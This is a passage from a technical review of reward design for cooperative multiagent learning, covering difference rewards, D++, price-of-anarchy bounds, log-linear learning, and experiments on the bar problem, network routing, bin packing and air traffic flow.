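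No other factored reward removes this equilibrium, because all factored rewards for the same G have the same equilibria. WLU and AU make it easier for an agent to see the effect of switching alone, but that effect is harmful.

The outcome that learning agents reach depends on how they start. An agent whose partner chooses A with probability p earns p on average from A and 2(1 − p) from B, so it prefers A only if p is above 2/3. Two learners that begin by choosing at random will therefore tend toward B. If they instead start from a random joint action and take turns switching to the better reply, they end up at A half the time.

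### Tasks that need several agents at once

The problem gets worse when a task needs more agents. *The Power of Suggestion* (Zerbel and Tumer, 2020) uses the example of a table that takes at least three agents to lift. An agent that tries to lift it alone is doing the right thing but gets no reward. Suppose that lifting the table is worth 1 and that each agent receives its WLU with a clamp of "absent".

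| Agents lifting | G | Reward of each lifter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

With four lifters, the task succeeds but nobody earns anything, because any three of them could have done it. *Distributed Planning for Serving Cooperative Tasks with Time Windows* (Yazıcıoğlu, Bhat and Aksaray, 2021) gives a similar case in which three robots move boxes that two could have moved, and all three earn zero. The zeros correctly show that one agent is free to work elsewhere. But all four lifters have the same reason to leave, and if two leave in the same round, the task fails.

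Having too few agents is the more serious problem for learning. If each agent tries to lift in 10% of rounds, three particular agents will all lift in about one round in a thousand. If the task needs six agents, they will all lift in about one round in a million. Until all the required agents lift in the same round, their rewards give no indication that lifting is worthwhile.

If the agents can earn something elsewhere, they also have a reason to stay away from a joint task. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues describe two robots that can each move light boxes at separate places, or move heavy boxes together at a third. Say each light job is worth 1 and the heavy job 100. With one robot on each light job, G is 2, and a robot that went to the heavy boxes alone would lose 1, so this is an equilibrium however much the heavy job is worth.

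### Rewarding an agent as if it had partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed a reward for such tasks that depends on imaginary partners. The designer calculates what G would be if n copies of agent i were present, and divides the improvement by n:

D++_i(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n.

Setting n = −1 removes the agent and gives the ordinary difference reward. The designer calculates the difference reward first, and then D++ with as many copies as the task could need. If the copies bring no higher reward, the agent receives its difference reward. Otherwise the designer tries one copy, then two, and so on, until the reward rises. A lone agent at the table needs two copies and receives ½, and an agent with one real partner needs one copy and receives 1. Once three agents are lifting, more copies add nothing, so the designer still needs the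 difference reward.

D++ is not factored. An agent that leaves a job worth 0.3 to lift the table alone raises its reward from 0.3 to 0.5 but lowers G by 0.3. The designer accepts this in the hope that others will join.

In tests with 12 simulated rovers, some points of interest counted as observed only when three rovers, or six in a harder version, were there together. Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward, and that it also worked well for teams with different types of rover. But Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, found that standard D++ failed when observing a point required a particular combination of types, because copies of one rover cannot replace a rover of another type. They had each rover learn which types of imaginary partner tended to produce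 a reward. This improved the team's performance by over 40% compared with choosing the types at random, and the advantage held with up to 15 types.

Rewards based on imaginary partners can also mislead agents. In Zerbel and Tumer's experiments, agents had to surround targets with several sides, one agent per side. A lone agent at a six-sided target gets a positive reward for its five imaginary partners, although five real ones are unlikely to come. Zerbel and Tumer therefore added a supervisor that replaces these partners with useless ones, which cuts the reward to zero. At three-sided targets, the supervisor suggests useful partners. Teams with such suggestions learned the desired behaviour more reliably.

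Another remedy is to reward exploration. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) tests a counterfactual exploration reward on rovers with a single point of interest and a team reward of either 0 or 1. Rovers given the counterfactual reward learned to coordinate, while rovers that each maximised the variety of their own exploration failed.

### The price of anarchy

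The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can be. It is the value of G at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible value. In the example with A and B it is 1/2, and for the robots with light and heavy boxes it is 2/100. Some papers use the inverse, which is never below 1.

*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) introduced the term "price of stability" for the same ratio at the best equilibrium. In a factored system the price of stability is always 1, because a joint action with the highest G is an equilibrium. Factoredness alone puts no lower limit on the price of anarchy, as the example of the heavy boxes shows.

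Adrian Vetta found such a limit in 2002 for a large class of problems. In these problems, G is 0 when nobody acts. It is also monotone, meaning that an additional action never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that an action adds the same or less when more of the others are already present. For example, if agents choose which targets to guard and G is the total value of the guarded targets, a second guard at a target adds nothing.

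Under these conditions, every pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible G if each agent's reward is its marginal contribution, G(z) − G(z_-i) (the WLU). To prove this, let z be an equilibrium and z* a joint action with the highest G.

1. Imagine that every agent performs its actions from both z and z*. Since G is monotone, this gives at least G(z*).
2. Now build up this combination by starting from z and adding the agents' actions from z* one at a time. By submodularity, agent i's action z_i* adds no more here than it would if only the other agents' actions z_-i were present. That amount is the reward agent i would get by switching from z_i to z_i*.
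3. Since z is an equilibrium, this reward is at most g_i(z). The additions therefore come to at most Σ g_i(z), and G(z*) ≤ G(z) + Σ g_i(z).
4. If the agents in z arrive one at a time, the amounts they add on arrival sum to G(z). By submodularity, each agent's marginal contribution, which is what it would add if it came last, is no larger. So Σ g_i(z) ≤ G(z), and G(z*) ≤ 2G(z).

The proof requires G to be defined when an agent performs two actions at once, even if no agent can do so. It also works for other rewards if each agent receives at least its marginal contribution and the rewards sum to at most G. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the conditions for Vetta's "valid utility games". The team reward violates the condition on the sum, but it has the same equilibria as WLU, so the guarantee also applies to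 it.

*Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no agent can improve, yet G can be arbitrarily close to half its best value. Agent 1 can guard target X, worth 1, or target Y, worth 1.1. Agent 2 can guard Y or target W, worth 0.1. If agent 1 guards Y, agent 2 would add nothing there, so it guards W. Agent 1 would earn only 1 at X, so neither moves. G is 1.2, but it would be 2.1 with agent 1 at X and agent 2 at Y. The ratio of these two values approaches 1/2 as the extra 0.1 at Y and the 0.1 at W both shrink toward zero.

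Some problems have better guarantees than Vetta's half. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues consider n robots that start from one station and m tasks that any one robot can complete in a single step. With WLU, every equilibrium achieves at least n/m of the best value, and every equilibrium is optimal if there are at least as many robots as tasks. Vetta's guarantee is stronger when there are more than twice as many tasks as robots.

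### When extra agents help more

When a task needs several agents, the objective is not submodular, so Vetta's guarantee does not apply. If the task needs three agents, for example, the third adds more than the first two.

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) studies monotone games in which the private utilities add up to G and each agent receives at least its marginal contribution. Without submodularity, the value of the worst equilibrium with n agents can be as low as 1/n of the best value. The robots with the heavy boxes can do even worse because their rewards don't meet these conditions. Each robot's marginal contribution to the heavy job is 100, so together they would receive 200 for a job worth 100.

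Bachrach and colleagues also show that if no group of agents can change their actions together so that every member gains, G is at least half of its best value, even without submodularity. Two agents both choosing A fail this test, since both would gain by moving to B together. With the team reward, the group of all agents can always gain together unless G is at its maximum, so only the best joint actions pass. But the agents would have to consider joint changes of action, and the number of these grows quickly with the size of the group.

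### Designing rewards for the worst case

Other rewards can have a better worst equilibrium than the marginal contribution. In the example with X, Y and W, suppose that two agents guarding the same target each receive half of its value. Agent 2 then earns 0.55 by joining agent 1 at Y, so it leaves W. Agent 1's reward falls to 0.55, so it moves to X, and G reaches 2.1. This reward is not factored, because agent 2's move raises its own reward while lowering G from 1.2 to 1.1, but that temporary loss gets the agents out of the poor equilibrium.

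However, one half is too generous when there are more agents. Suppose two agents guard a target worth 1, but each could instead guard a separate target worth 0.5. A third agent can guard only the target worth 1 or do nothing. If a third guard at that target earns nothing, no agent has a reason to move, and G stays at 1 although it could be 2.

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) showed in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* how to calculate the exact price of anarchy for such rewards and how to choose the rewards that maximize it. Their method applies when G is a sum over resources and each resource's value w(k) depends only on the number k of agents that use it. An agent receives s(k) for each resource it uses with k − 1 others.

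To find the worst case, they sort the resources by who uses them. At a given resource, a agents are present only at the equilibrium, b only at the best joint action, and x at both. Let θ(a, x, b) be the amount of resources of this type. The worst case is then the solution of a linear program, an optimisation in which the unknowns appear only in weighted sums:

maximise Σ w(b + x) θ(a, x, b)

subject to Σ w(a + x) θ(a, x, b) = 1,

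Σ [a·s(a + x) − b·s(a + x + 1)] θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0, and θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0.

The objective is the best possible G, and the equality sets G at the equilibrium to 1. The next condition requires that the agents' total gain not be positive when each in turn moves to its best action while the others stay put. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum of this objective. Paccagnan and colleagues show that smoothness, the usual technique for such bounds, gives overly pessimistic results for these problems.

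For guarding targets, w(k) is 1 whenever k is at least 1. With WLU, a worst case has two types of target with equal total value. Targets of the first type have one guard at the equilibrium and a different one at the best joint action, while targets of the second type have a guard only at the best joint action. The best G is then twice the equilibrium G, which matches Vetta's bound of one half. If two guards at the same target instead each receive a share t of its value, and three or more receive nothing, the maximum ratio becomes 1 plus the larger of 1 − t and 2t. When t is too small, agents don't move to guarded targets that the current guard could leave, and when it is too large, they stay at targets that another agent already guards. The best choice is t = 1/3, which guarantees at least 60% of the best G at any equilibrium.

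A second linear program finds the best shares directly. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) sets it up for n agents with only n + 1 unknowns: the n rewards and the bound. For guarding targets, the best possible guarantee with any number of agents is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The drawback of this improvement is that the best joint action may no longer be an equilibrium when the reward is not factored. Suppose agent 1 can guard only a target worth 1, and agent 2 can join it or guard another target worth 0.3. With t = 1/3, agent 2 joins agent 1, so the only equilibrium has a G of 1. The best joint action has a G of 1.3, and it is the only equilibrium with WLU.

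Konda and colleagues found another drawback when agents have little time. In their setup, no agent starts at a target, and the agents take turns choosing their best actions. They studied what value of G is guaranteed after each agent has moved once. The values in the table come from their formula for guarding targets.

| Share for each guard with 1, 2, 3, 4 guards present | Guarantee at the worst equilibrium | Guarantee after one round |
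|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (WLU) | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0.33, 0, 0 | 60% | 43% |
| 1, 0.42, 0.25, 0.18, and so on | 63% | 0% |

With the last set of shares, later agents may keep joining crowded targets, and one round is too short for the others to move away. Adding any fixed number of rounds still doesn't raise the best guarantee above 50%.

The guarantees depend on how much value extra agents keep adding. Konda and colleagues measure this by the curvature C, which is 1 if an additional agent eventually adds nothing and 0 if every agent adds as much as the first. An equilibrium achieves at least 1/(1 + C) of the best possible value under WLU, and at least 1 − C/e under the best reward design. With C = ½, these guarantees are 67% and 82%.

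Worst cases may also be rare. In 100 random problems with 20 agents, 30 targets and a 50% chance that each agent's defence succeeds, Konda and colleagues found that the designs differed only slightly in average performance. Performance hardly changed after two rounds. A designer who isn't particularly worried about the worst case therefore has little reason to give up factoredness.

### How much do the worst equilibria matter?

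Piliouras and colleagues argue that the price of anarchy can be a poor guide to what learning agents do. They show that the worst equilibrium in standard congestion-game examples is unstable, so agents that gradually adjust their behaviour move away from it. These examples leave agents exactly indifferent between good and bad choices in order to make the price of anarchy as bad as possible. A slight change to an example can make the bad equilibrium stable, but then only agents that start very close to it end up there.

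The example with targets X, Y and W behaves this way. Agent 1 prefers Y to X only if agent 2 guards Y less than about 9% of the time, and agent 2 prefers W only if agent 1 guards Y more than about 91% of the time. Learners that begin by choosing at random are unlikely to end up with agent 1 guarding Y and agent 2 guarding W.

A poor equilibrium is a realistic danger, however, when a task needs many agents. Suppose six robots can each do a light job worth 1, or all go to a heavy job worth 100. A robot does better on average at the heavy job only if the chance of finding all five others there is above 1%. If they choose independently, each must be there more than about 40% of the time. Robots that start by dividing their time evenly among ten jobs will therefore settle on the light ones.

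The ratio also depends on where the designer sets the zero of G. If we add 10 to every value of G in the example with A and B, the price of anarchy rises from 1/2 to 11/12, although the agents face the same choices. The ratio is informative only if G = 0 has a real meaning, such as no targets guarded.

In other cases the price of anarchy understates how bad the outcomes are, because the agents never settle at an equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some congestion games with very large populations, agents that react strongly to delays keep overshooting the equilibrium. If delays grow with the p-th power of traffic, the average total delay can be 2^p times the lowest possible, which is far worse than at the equilibrium.

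### Escaping from a poor equilibrium

Agents that make only improving moves cannot leave a poor equilibrium. Log-linear learning lets them make occasional mistakes. At each step, one agent chosen at random computes its private utility for each of its actions, given the others' current actions. It then picks one by the exponential rule described earlier, choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(g_i(a, z_-i)/T).

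If the game has an exact potential P, the long-run probability of each joint action z is proportional to exp(P(z)/T). This follows from comparing two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action. When agent i is chosen, its probability of moving from z to z′ divided by its probability of moving back is exp([g_i(z′) − g_i(z)]/T), which equals exp([P(z′) − P(z)]/T). With these long-run probabilities, moves from z to z′ are therefore as frequent as moves from z′ to z. As T approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the joint actions with the highest potential.

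With the team reward in the example with A and B, P equals G. At T = 0.2, both agents choose B 99.3% of the time in the long run. If both start with A, one of them must first switch to B by mistake. This happens about once in 150 steps, and half of the time that agent switches back before its partner follows, so they need about 300 steps to reach B. At T = 0.1, they almost always choose B in the long run, but they need about 44,000 steps to get there.

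Factoredness alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose both agents receive 3 when both choose A, 2 when both choose B, and 0 otherwise. This reward is factored for the original G because, whatever the partner chooses, it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as G does. But the reward's potential is highest when both choose A, so log-linear learning favours the equilibrium with the lower G. Difference utilities avoid this problem because they make G itself an exact potential.

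The standard procedure also requires that only one agent change at a time and that this agent be able to calculate its utility for actions it did not take. In Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues' system, each robot calculates these utilities from the plans of the robots that could serve the same tasks. The robots settle their plans by exchanging messages before they set out, so their mistakes use computing time but don't cause tasks to fail.

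In one simulation, ten robots used log-linear learning with WLU and T = 0.2 to choose among seven tasks worth 30 in total. After 300 steps, the average value over 100 runs was 27.87, and no run ended below 25. When the robots always chose their best action instead, they usually settled within 20 steps, with an average of 23.78. Only 29 of 1,000 such runs reached 30, and one ended at 11. With 15 robots and 30 tasks, log-linear learning reached an average of 74.5 after 600 steps and a maximum of 80. It is unknown how close this was to the optimum, because there were about 10^39 joint plans, too many to check.

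The method produced these results quickly, but it can be very slow. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues point out that the time it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of agents in some potential games and exponentially in others.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Even reaching a poor equilibrium can take too long. Konda and colleagues note that agents taking turns to improve may need exponentially many moves. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game by any method is, in general, as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for a solution that no small change can improve. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of these problems have no fast algorithm.

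A game without a potential may have no pure equilibrium. A finite game always has an equilibrium if agents can randomise, but Piliouras and colleagues note that computing one exactly is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, another class for which a fast general method is thought unlikely.

Finding the best joint action is even harder for many of the problems in this section. Paccagnan describes the general task of allocating agents to resources as computationally intractable, so designers settle for a guaranteed fraction of the best value. Log-linear learning does not avoid this difficulty, because it is guaranteed to reach the best joint action but with no limit on how long that takes.

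## What did the original experiments find?

Log-linear learning eventually reaches the best joint action, but only if agents can calculate their utility for actions they did not take. Between 1999 and 2003, Wolpert, Tumer and colleagues simulated agents that knew only the rewards they had received and had a limited number of rounds. They tested several problems to see which rewards led to a high G within those rounds.

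### The bar problem

The 1999 bar problem studied by Wolpert and colleagues had 168 agents and seven nights. A night with y visitors added α·y·exp(−y/6) to the week's G, so it was worth most with six visitors. Six visitors on every night would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the group. In one version of the problem, α was 1 for every night, and in the other it was 7 for one night and 0 for the rest.

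The experiments compared three rewards: an equal share of each night's contribution, the team reward, and WLU with the agent's action clamped to staying at home. The agents were simple learners like those in the 2001 clamping experiments, but with a temperature that fell over time. The times in the table are averages over 50 runs, and the values of G are from a typical run.

| Reward | G in week 2,000, all nights count | Weeks to reach the best G, one night counts | Weeks to reach the best G, all nights count |
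|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 3.25 | never | never |
| Team reward | 6.01 | 1,250 | 6,500 |
| WLU | 13.05 | about 250 | about 200 |

The best possible G is 13.2 when all nights count. The WLU agents reached this value, with six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

With equal shares, G fell as the agents learned. A visitor's share, exp(−y/6), is highest on the emptiest night, so the agents move away from crowds until every night has 24 visitors, which gives a G of only 3.1. Agents that pick nights at random would average 3.5, because chance leaves some nights less crowded than others, and a quiet night raises G by more than a busy night lowers it.

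Equal shares do even worse when only one night counts. An agent that attends that night always gets some reward, however crowded it is, and an agent that attends any other night gets none. Every agent therefore has a reason to attend that night, although G is highest when only six do.

Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning rate and temperatures for all three rewards. This may have disadvantaged the team reward, which worked best at much higher temperatures in the clamping experiments. WLU with the stay-at-home clamp still outperformed it there when both had suitable settings, so WLU's advantage is real, but the exact factors of 5 and 30 are less reliable.

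The WLU in these runs was not perfectly factored, because it clamped only the agent's choice for the current week and did not account for how that choice might change what others did later. This shortcut did not visibly hurt performance, since the agents affected one another only slightly, through their rewards. In a variant where some agents had to follow others to the bar, Wolpert and Tumer found that the same shortcut could lead to the worst possible G.

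### How much more learnable was WLU?

Wolpert and Tumer explained the faster learning with the gradient form of learnability, which they calculated for an even spread of 24 agents per night. Let φ(y) = y·exp(−y/6), which has the slope φ′(y) = (1 − y/6)·exp(−y/6). G has a slope of φ′(24) with respect to another agent's attendance on any of the seven nights. The term that WLU subtracts has the same slope on the six nights that the agent did not attend, so those slopes cancel. On the agent's own night, the difference is φ′(24) − φ′(23). By the theorem given earlier, WLU is more learnable than G by a factor of

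√7 × |φ′(24)| / |φ′(24) − φ′(23)| = 2.65 × 0.0549 / 0.00636 ≈ 23.

The 1999 report contains an equivalent formula but gives its value as about 11, and the shorter paper on the bar problem repeats that number. Reversing one sign in the formula gives 10.7, so Wolpert and Tumer probably made an arithmetic error. At this joint action, WLU was about twice as learnable as they thought.

The ratio changes as the agents learn. At the best arrangement, G is at its peak on each night with six visitors, so it is almost flat there. The ratio is close to zero for an agent on one of those nights, yet WLU agents stay on them.

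### A new link that slows everybody down

The bar agents all had the same choices and affected one another directly. In a network, one agent's choice can also raise costs several steps away, which is how Braess' paradox arises. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the paradox with two roads between two towns. Each road has a narrow stretch, where each traveller's cost is 10x if x travellers use it, and a wide stretch, where the cost is 50 + x. The narrow stretch comes first on the north road and last on the south road. If six travellers divide evenly between the roads, each has a total cost of 30 + 53 = 83.

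A new link with a cost of 10 + x now connects the end of the north road's narrow stretch to the start of the south road's narrow stretch. A traveller can use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones, which cuts a lone traveller's cost from 61 to 31.

With six travellers, the link leaves everyone worse off. The first to switch from the north road has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 lower than before. But the cost rises by 10 for each of the three travellers on the south road and falls by only 1 for each of the two left on the north road, so the total cost rises by 26. More travellers switch for the same reason, until two are using each of the three routes and everybody has a cost of 92. At that point, nobody can lower their own cost by switching back alone.

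Real road networks can behave this way. *D3C* (2020), which proposes a way for learning agents to compromise, cites New York City, where the mayor closed Broadway near Times Square in 2009 to relieve congestion.

Wolpert and Tumer simulated this layout, which they call the Hex network, with packets in place of travellers. Each router had a cost that depended on its average load over a recent period. They compared routers that learned from a WLU with "ideal shortest-path" routers, which knew the current load on every router and sent each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet. The table gives the average cost per packet.

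| Packets sent at a time | Shortest path, without link | Shortest path, with link | WLU, without link | WLU, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

With four packets, the shortest-path routers' cost was almost exactly the 87.23 that game theory predicts at the Nash equilibrium. The WLU routers avoided most of the increase caused by the link, but they still did slightly worse with it than without it. They had little to gain from the link at this load, because even the best possible use of it lowers the cost only to 71.85.

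Wolpert and Tumer tested three other network layouts, the largest with 18 routers. Their tables cover 26 combinations of layout, cost formula and load. Under shortest-path routing, adding links raised the cost in 18 of the 26, by as much as 31%. With the WLU routers, it raised the cost in five, by at most 7%.

These results depend on help that a real router would not have. Each router used a crude learner that never explored. For each option, it looked up the most similar loads it had seen and assumed that the reward would be the same. To imitate a better learner, Wolpert and Tumer let a "full-knowledge" version of the method make about half the decisions. That version calculated the reward for each option from the current loads on all routers. They stress that their method beat shortest-path routing despite having less information, but it did not have less information when making those decisions.

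Without any full-knowledge decisions, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routers on the Hex network and worse on the largest network. A small share of such decisions was enough to put them ahead there, and they needed very few on the other two networks.

The Hex results also provide no evidence that WLU's subtracted term helps. To calculate a router's WLU, Wolpert and Tumer removed all traffic with the same destination, as a rough guess at the router's effect set. The Hex network has only one destination, so this removed all the traffic and made the subtracted term zero. The routers were in effect learning from the total cost, which is the team reward. Their success is still good evidence for factoredness. The study did not separately test the team reward on the networks with two destinations, where it would differ from WLU.

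Even the full-knowledge version was not optimal. Because costs depended on recent average loads, each packet sent raised the cost of later ones, and the routers' rewards did not include this delayed effect. Wolpert and Tumer prove, for a single router with two links, that always minimizing the cost of current traffic can lead to higher costs in the long run.

### Packing bins

Routing and bar attendance naturally involve many agents, but Wolpert and colleagues also turned ordinary search problems into collectives by giving each variable its own learner. In one, 20 agents each placed one item in a bin, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible without putting more than 12 units in any bin.

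The number of bins in use is a poor training signal because it changes only when a bin empties or a new one comes into use. The agents therefore learned from a smoother penalty. A bin holding x units adds x(12 − x) if x is at most 12, its capacity, and (x − 6)² if it is overfull. An empty or exactly full bin adds nothing. When the clamp is "in no bin", an agent's WLU depends only on the bin it chose, while the team reward depends on every bin.

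Wolpert and colleagues tried the learners alone and combined with simulated annealing. The table gives the number of bins in use after 200 steps, over 25 runs.

| Method | Average | Best run | Worst run | Runs within one bin of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WLU with annealing | 3.32 | 2 | 8 | 72% |
| WLU alone | 3.52 | 2 | 7 | 64% |
| Annealing alone | 6.00 | 4 | 7 | 0% |
| Team reward with annealing | 7.84 | 6 | 10 | 0% |
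| Team reward alone | 7.84 | 6 | 9 | 0% |

The choice of reward accounted for nearly all the difference in results. Adding annealing to WLU reduced the number of bins used by 0.2 on average, which is within the margin of error, and adding it to the team reward did not reduce it. But WLU was less reliable than its average suggests, because its worst run with annealing used more bins than any run of annealing alone.

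Annealing beat the team reward, but Wolpert and colleagues attribute this to tuning its settings more carefully. They also estimate, by extrapolating from annealing's progress after 15,000 steps, that it would need over 1,000 times as long to match WLU. The comparison leaves out the standard bin-packing rules, such as sorting the items by size and putting each into the first bin with room. Those rules take a fraction of a second and come close to the best solution. Wolpert and colleagues present their method as a general tool that will rarely be the best one for a particular problem, so the experiment is better evidence about rewards than about how to pack bins.

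### Music formats and faulty components

In the same paper's music-format problem, learners with WLU and a clamp of "all four formats" improved G about a hundred times faster than simulated annealing did. They also outperformed learners with the Groves-like clamp of "no format" by a factor of more than 100. Wolpert and colleagues combined both rewards with annealing, so the two groups of learners differed only in the clamp.

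In the problem with inaccurate measuring devices, Tumer and Wolpert give device j the error a_j and set n_j to 1 when the device is in the set and to 0 when it is not. The agents have to minimise

|Σ n_j a_j| / Σ n_j,

the size of the average error. Tumer and Wolpert took the problem from physicists who studied it as a model of building machines from tiny, unreliable parts.

The original experiments ran each method 50 times on each of 20 sets of devices. All agents chose at random for the first 20 steps, then began learning, a few agents at a time, so that they did not all change behaviour at once. Each learner kept two estimates, one for including its device and one for leaving it out.

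As the number of agents rose to 1,000, only AU gained more from the extra devices than random choice did. This is the clearest case in the early work where WLU was not a good enough substitute for AU. Tumer and Wolpert left simulated annealing out of the comparison because the runs were too short for it to work properly.

The researchers deliberately used very simple learners to isolate the effect of the rewards, and expected better learners to improve the results. Better learners might also narrow the gaps between rewards, since an agent that is good at finding a weak signal in noise gains less when the designer removes the noise. The early experiments cannot settle this because none varied learner quality and the reward together.

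### Tests by other groups

Two later studies used the bar problem's reward curve in the beach problem, where 100 agents share a beach with six sections and each section is worth most with six visitors. Each episode has five steps, and at each step an agent can move to a neighbouring section or stay where it is. The best possible G is 11.04, with 70 agents on one section and six on each of the others. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.

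*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) compared four rewards. Agents that received their own section's contribution or the team reward did worst. The difference reward did better, but it reached the best G only when the agents had at least 15 moves per episode. A new method, resource abstraction, did better still. It puts the sections into groups and penalises agents on an overcrowded section according to the attendance of its whole group.

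Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same learning settings. The same two rewards did worst, but the difference reward was among the best, whereas Malialis and colleagues had seen it level off at about 8. They also found an error in the published formula for the difference reward. The subtracted term began with x instead of x − 1, and should have been (x − 1)·exp(−(x − 1)/6).

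That error would matter a lot if it was also in the program. The faulty formula equals −0.18 times the section's contribution, so it penalises agents most when a section has exactly six visitors. An agent in such a section would do better to join the crowd of 70, so the best arrangement would not be an equilibrium. But agents with this reward should have ended up far below 8, so the mistake may have been only in the text. A copy of the paper from 2019 has the correct formula and still reports the lower results, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

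Rădulescu and colleagues also explain why resource abstraction works on the beach. The penalty is mildest in the smallest group, so the agents crowd onto a section that has a group to itself. The designer has to know in advance that the solution is to sacrifice one section. The researchers then tested a road network shaped like the one in Braess' paradox, with 50 agents and three routes. When each road was worth most at exactly its capacity, the difference reward led to the best G, but none of the groupings they tried did.

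The difference reward also kept its advantage in larger groups. With 1,000 agents on 20 beach sections, Malialis and colleagues found that it did far better than the selfish and team rewards, though not as well as resource abstraction with a good grouping. The ranking was the same when 500 simulated cars chose among nine traffic lanes, even when a quarter of the drivers refused to take part and stayed in their lanes.

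These two studies confirm the main finding of 1999, that a difference reward beats both selfish and team rewards in crowded systems. The Brussels study is the more independent of the two, because Devlin and Kudenko had earlier written a paper on difference rewards with Tumer and the Brussels group had not. Both studies stayed close to the original problem and used simple learners.

### Air traffic

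The work on air traffic comes closest to a practical application. Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, cite a US Federal Aviation Administration estimate of more than 322,000 hours of delays in 2005, at a cost of over three billion dollars. They placed learning agents at fixed points that aircraft fly through, one agent per point. Each agent set how far apart aircraft had to stay as they passed its point, which slowed traffic or sped it up.

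Tumer and Agogino tested the agents in FACET, an air traffic simulator that NASA developed and the aviation authority uses. Agents with individual rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that had the team reward, and by up to 67% compared with Monte Carlo estimation, which they describe as a current industry approach. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, the agents could also delay departures and reroute aircraft, and the reductions rose to as much as 80% and 85%, respectively.

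A difference reward is harder to calculate here than in the bar problem, where removing a visitor lowers the night's attendance by one. The agents in this system are separate from the aircraft, which would still be flying if an agent were removed. Malialis and colleagues point out that the designer has to estimate the subtracted term in such cases. The reward is then factored only if errors in the estimate do not depend on the agent's own action.

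These tests were also small. Agogino and Tumer's *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic* used 300 aircraft and two points of congestion. It replaced reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method, which keeps and varies the agents that score best. Scoring each agent with a difference evaluation gave a 30% improvement over scoring it with the collective objective, G, so the benefit is not limited to reinforcement learning.

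The percentages from the two studies with reinforcement learning are best cases, and the same research group designed the rewards and chose the methods to compare them with. The simulator is realistic, but no agent in these studies directed real aircraft. A controller would also have to know how the system behaves while the agents are still learning.

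## Can the conditions be measured, and what happens when they hold only in part?

Several rewards in these experiments, such as the bar agents' WLU, were only roughly factored, yet agents given them still did better than agents given the team reward. A designer who wants to predict whether an imperfect reward will work has to measure how far it departs from the two conditions.

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, measure both conditions by sampling. Their degree of factoredness at a joint action z is

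F_i(z) = (number of sampled z′ with [g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0) / (number of sampled z′),

where each z′ differs from z only in what agent i does. The product is positive when g_i and G both rise or both fall, so F_i is the share of agent i's changes on which its reward and G agree. Read literally, the formula counts a change that affects neither g_i nor G as a disagreement. Agogino and Tumer write that the team reward always has a degree of 1, but this is true only if the designer leaves such ties out or counts them as agreements.

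For learnability, they let z′ differ from z in everyone's actions and average a ratio over the samples:

L_i(z) = average of [ |g_i(z_i′, z_-i) − g_i(z)| / |g_i(z_i, z_-i′) − g_i(z)| ].

This compares the same two effects as the 1999 definition, but the 1999 definition divides one average by another instead of averaging ratios. Some later papers, such as *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014), call factoredness "alignment" and learnability "sensitivity".

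### The equal share on the channel

On the channel with twelve agents, when x agents send and split G equally, each receives 10 − x. As noted earlier, an agent that joins k other senders moves its own reward and G in the same direction only when k is at most 4 or at least 10. If each of the 11 other agents sends with probability ½, the two move together in 574 of the 2,048 equally likely cases, so the average degree of factoredness is 28%.

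If the others send with probability ¼ instead, the degree is 89%, and the reward looks nearly factored. But agents still gain by joining until nine are sending, where the degree is 0 for every agent. A sender that quits loses 1 while G rises by 7, and a silent agent that joins gains nothing while G falls by 9. A high degree is therefore reassuring only if the designer has sampled the joint actions that learning will lead to.

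Now suppose the agent and four others are sending, and the sampled alternative has the agent silent and seven others sending. The agent's share falls from 5 to 0 if only the agent switches and from 5 to 2 if only the others do, so the ratio of the two drops is 5/3. The same switches lower the team reward G from 25 to 24 and from 25 to 16, so its ratio is 1/9.

The average of these ratios is undefined in such a small game, because in about one sample in six, four others are sending again and the denominator is zero. Dividing the averages instead, as in the 1999 definition, gives a learnability of 2.8 for the equal share, about 14 times the 0.20 found earlier for the team reward. However, the equal share often rewards the agent for the wrong choice.

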